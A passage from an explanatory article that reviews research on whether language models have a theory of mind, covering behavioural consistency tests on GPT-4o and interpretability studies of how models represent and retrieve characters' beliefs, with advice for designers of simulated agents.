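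A builder could use the list to diagnose a simulated person who acts strangely. If Joan treats Pete as though he had read the survey, the builder can write out what each of them knows and run the scene again. If she now behaves sensibly, the agent needs a better record of people's knowledge. If she doesn't, the agent isn't using its model of Pete, so making that model more accurate won't help.

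## Whether a passed test shows a model of other minds

A language model that predicts Joan will vote against the closure may have worked out that she thinks her customers drive, or it may have relied on the fact that shopkeepers in its training text usually oppose such plans. Both lead to the same answer, so a test that scores only the answer doesn't show which happened. Researchers have tried to find out by checking whether a model's answers to many related questions could all come from one theory of how minds work, and by examining what happens inside the network while it answers.

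### Whether the answers fit one theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that anyone with a theory of mind has a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model may differ from the human one, but it should have three properties:

- **Coherence:** it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict actions.
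- **Abstractness:** it works in the same way in situations that differ only on the surface.
- **Consistency:** if it explains an action by certain beliefs and desires, it also predicts that action from them.

In their test of coherence, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked which container he would open.

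Jason should cross the room only if he thinks that the basket holds a fruit he likes and the box doesn't. That is the case in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. But GPT-4o's answers agreed better with a rule that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of crossing the room than with simpler rules, including one that always chose the box.

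To test abstractness, the researchers moved the problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Every situation with the fruit has an exact counterpart here, except that the character waits instead of walking. If GPT-4o used one theory for both, its answers about the fruit should predict its answers about the films.

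| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Differences in the time and effort required may explain part of this, since someone who would cross a room for an orange might not wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. But a person who chooses the option that takes more time or effort usually has the same kind of reason in both settings, so these differences alone seem unlikely to have reduced the correlation for likes to 0.18.

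GPT-4o also failed the consistency tests, which stayed within a single setting. In the more lenient test, the researchers took the mental states that GPT-4o had inferred from an action and checked whether it would predict the same action from them. A model would fail if it explained Jason's walk to the basket by saying that he likes apples and thinks the box is full of them, because it should then predict that he stays by the box. A model with strange ideas about people could still pass if it used the same ideas to infer mental states and to predict actions.

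A builder can keep the inferences consistent with the model's action predictions by using ordinary code to calculate them from those predictions with Bayes' rule, as LAIP does. The answers still wouldn't be abstract, because GPT-4o's predictions changed between the fruit and the films.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, though they expect other language models to perform similarly. They didn't give the tests to people, so it is unclear how close to perfect a human score would be. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on a newer model.

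Newer evidence comes from Sohail and colleagues, who wrote several programs that choose moves in games in different ways and checked which best predicted each group's choices. One program learns only which moves have worked, another tracks what the opponent tends to do, and a third also considers how its own moves affect the opponent. The third predicted people's choices best in the game between employee and employer. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent. This is more flexible than one would expect from GPT-4o's results, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would treat fruit and films alike. A program can also predict a player's choices well without matching how the player made them.

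### Finding beliefs in the network

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. To find out what the activations contain, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one property from them. A common kind calculates

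p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where x is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability that the property is present, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of belief inside two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of two versions. They added a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes on the models' attention heads to tell whether it was true and whether Noor would think so. In Mistral, many heads encoded whether the sentence was true. Probes on most heads could not identify Noor's belief, but those on a small group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

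Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons for caution about probes. A powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself, and the model may never use the information the probe finds. The first matters less with a probe as simple as the one above. Researchers can address the second with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction their probes associated with a statement the character falsely believes.

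| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct | Both correct for the same story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Pushing in random directions made little difference, so the models' answers seem to depend on this information. Mistral became better at separating Noor's view from the facts. DeepSeek gained on one kind of question, lost on the other and hardly improved on pairs, so it may only have become more likely to treat characters as mistaken. The direction the researchers found with questions about beliefs also raised Mistral's score from 30% to 40% on predicting what mistaken characters would do.

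Another 2024 study, by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues, found that these representations are fragile. As van Duijn and colleagues report, a model's representation of the facts was fairly stable, but its representation of another person's beliefs shifted when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. This might help explain why Zhang's characters sometimes began to leak secrets when only the layout of the scene changed.

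### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can find a belief in the network without showing how the model retrieves it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the retrieval in Llama-3-70B, using stories such as one where Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, and stores the labels of the character and object with the matching drink. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these two steps a lookback.

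Their best evidence comes from a swap between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first, where the right answer was "coffee". When they copied a late layer, the answer changed to "tea", the word the model had already retrieved. When they copied a middle layer, it changed to "beer", which isn't the right answer in either story. This makes sense if the middle layer held something like "the drink mentioned first", which means tea in the second story but beer in the first.

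The model also records who can see whom. In some stories, Bob can't see what Carla does, so the right answer about his belief is "unknown". When the researchers copied in activations from a version in which he can see her, the model's answer changed to the drink. These experiments used only stories on which the model had answered correctly, so they explain its successes better than its failures.

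In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for what marks information as a belief. Their models read that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. They found that the models store a colour the same way whether it is believed or real, and select between the two only when they reach the question. Changing the stored colour affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief.

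They also found that models store a belief in much the same way whether the text states it or only implies it by describing what the person saw. But the models with about 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably infer the implied beliefs, while those with 7 billion could. This is another reason to state Joan's beliefs in the prompt, at least with a very small model.

### The same machinery for beliefs and photographs

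Sahin and colleagues asked whether the parts of a language model that handle false beliefs do anything else. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves. A third task uses two lines of Python. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps the old contents when `a` changes, but after `b = a` it doesn't. In each task, the model has to recognise whether a belief, photo or variable still matches the current state of things.

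They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt to another and measured how much the answer shifted. In Qwen2.5-14B, a group of heads mostly in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief matched the facts, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The heads that detected the mismatch were largely the same in all three tasks. The effects of individual heads correlated at 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks, and at 0.87 between the belief and code tasks.

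The researchers then tested whether a signal from one task would work in another. They added the average difference between mismatched and matched cases to the output of 22 of the mismatch heads. The table shows how far this shifted the answers, as a percentage of the shift produced by the signal from the same task.

| Task the model was answering | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
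|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On questions about beliefs, the signal from photographs worked slightly better than the signal from beliefs. The other transfers were weaker, so the tasks overlap only partly. A further experiment suggests that the signal works by directing the later attention heads to the old or the new location. Removing the signal from a false-belief story made those heads attend more to the truck's current location.

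Steele, Wen and Han (2026) reach a similar conclusion by another method in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They trained a control on one kind of context in three models with about 3 billion parameters, and it also worked on other kinds, including paintings, beliefs, the past and hypothetical situations. The models did not handle beliefs differently from the other contexts. However, the stories stated each belief outright, so the models never had to work it out from what someone had seen.

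Neither result rules out other parts that deal only with beliefs. Sahin and colleagues studied first-order beliefs in two models, using three story templates. They didn't test a character who sees the truck move and is later told, wrongly, that it has moved back. Steele and colleagues warn that their method, which searches for directions that change the answer, might find one that the model doesn't normally use. They compared their results with random directions to make this less likely.

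### Whether general machinery counts as theory of mind

A critic could argue that these models have no theory of mind because they treat Alice like a photograph, as a record that can be out of date. On this view, the models have a general ability to tell outdated records from current ones, which is enough to pass the test psychologists happened to choose. Bloom and German made a similar complaint about the Sally-Anne task.

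One reply is that people may also use general mental abilities to understand minds, but the evidence is mixed. Brain imaging links reasoning about minds to the right temporoparietal junction, which responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Some older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail Sally-Anne, which also suggests that people have an ability specific to understanding minds. But three-year-olds tend to fail both tasks, and Alicia Callejas and colleagues (2011) questioned whether the brain studies had measured theory of mind or working memory. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn against dismissing an ability because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way, a tendency some philosophers call anthropocentric bias.

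Muchovej and colleagues require a theory of mind to work across different settings, so generality alone isn't a good reason to deny that a model has one. A stronger objection is that detecting a mismatch is only a small part of understanding someone. A photograph of the high street can be out of date, but it can't want anything, distrust the council or decide how to vote. Predicting Joan's vote requires linking her beliefs and desires to her actions, which these experiments hardly tested. GPT-4o's results fit this distinction, since its inferences about beliefs carried over between settings much better than its inferences about likes. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has examined GPT-4o in the same way as the open models.

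### What a designer needs to know

Muchovej and colleagues think it matters whether a model has a theory of mind, because a model with one would probably make reasonable predictions in situations far from its training data. Simulations often involve such situations. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that was trained on taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible streets. A model simulating a town's residents might fail in the same way if the council closed a street.

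A model can also appear to understand people when it is recalling published research. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which models predicted how people would answer a version of the violin story. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the original container a probability of 80 to 85%, but people actually gave it 59 to 71%. GPT-5 mentioned research findings, such as "studies show 80–90% choose the original container", in 46 to 62% of its written reasoning, and the curse of knowledge in only 15 to 21%. The figures it recalled were too high, and it would have none to recall for Joan's high street.

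A designer still doesn't have to settle whether the model has a theory of mind. The designer needs reliable behaviour under new conditions, and testing that requires only the model's answers. Looking inside the network requires access that companies rarely give for their best models, and Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has intervened on an agent's representations of beliefs while it was interacting with others.

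The tests from the fruit and film study are easy to adapt. A designer could change the dispute from the high street to a library's opening hours, without changing anyone's reasons or what they stand to lose, and see whether the agents behave the same way. The designer could also ask the agent playing Pete why Joan refused to sign a petition, then give those reasons to a fresh copy of the agent and ask what Joan will do. People should take the same tests, because a simulated Pete who is more consistent than real neighbours would be unrealistic too.

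Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the designer also needs a case with a known outcome. If another town closed its high street after the model's training ended, and researchers interviewed shopkeepers before and after the closure, the designer could simulate the shopkeepers from the earlier interviews and compare the predictions with the later ones.
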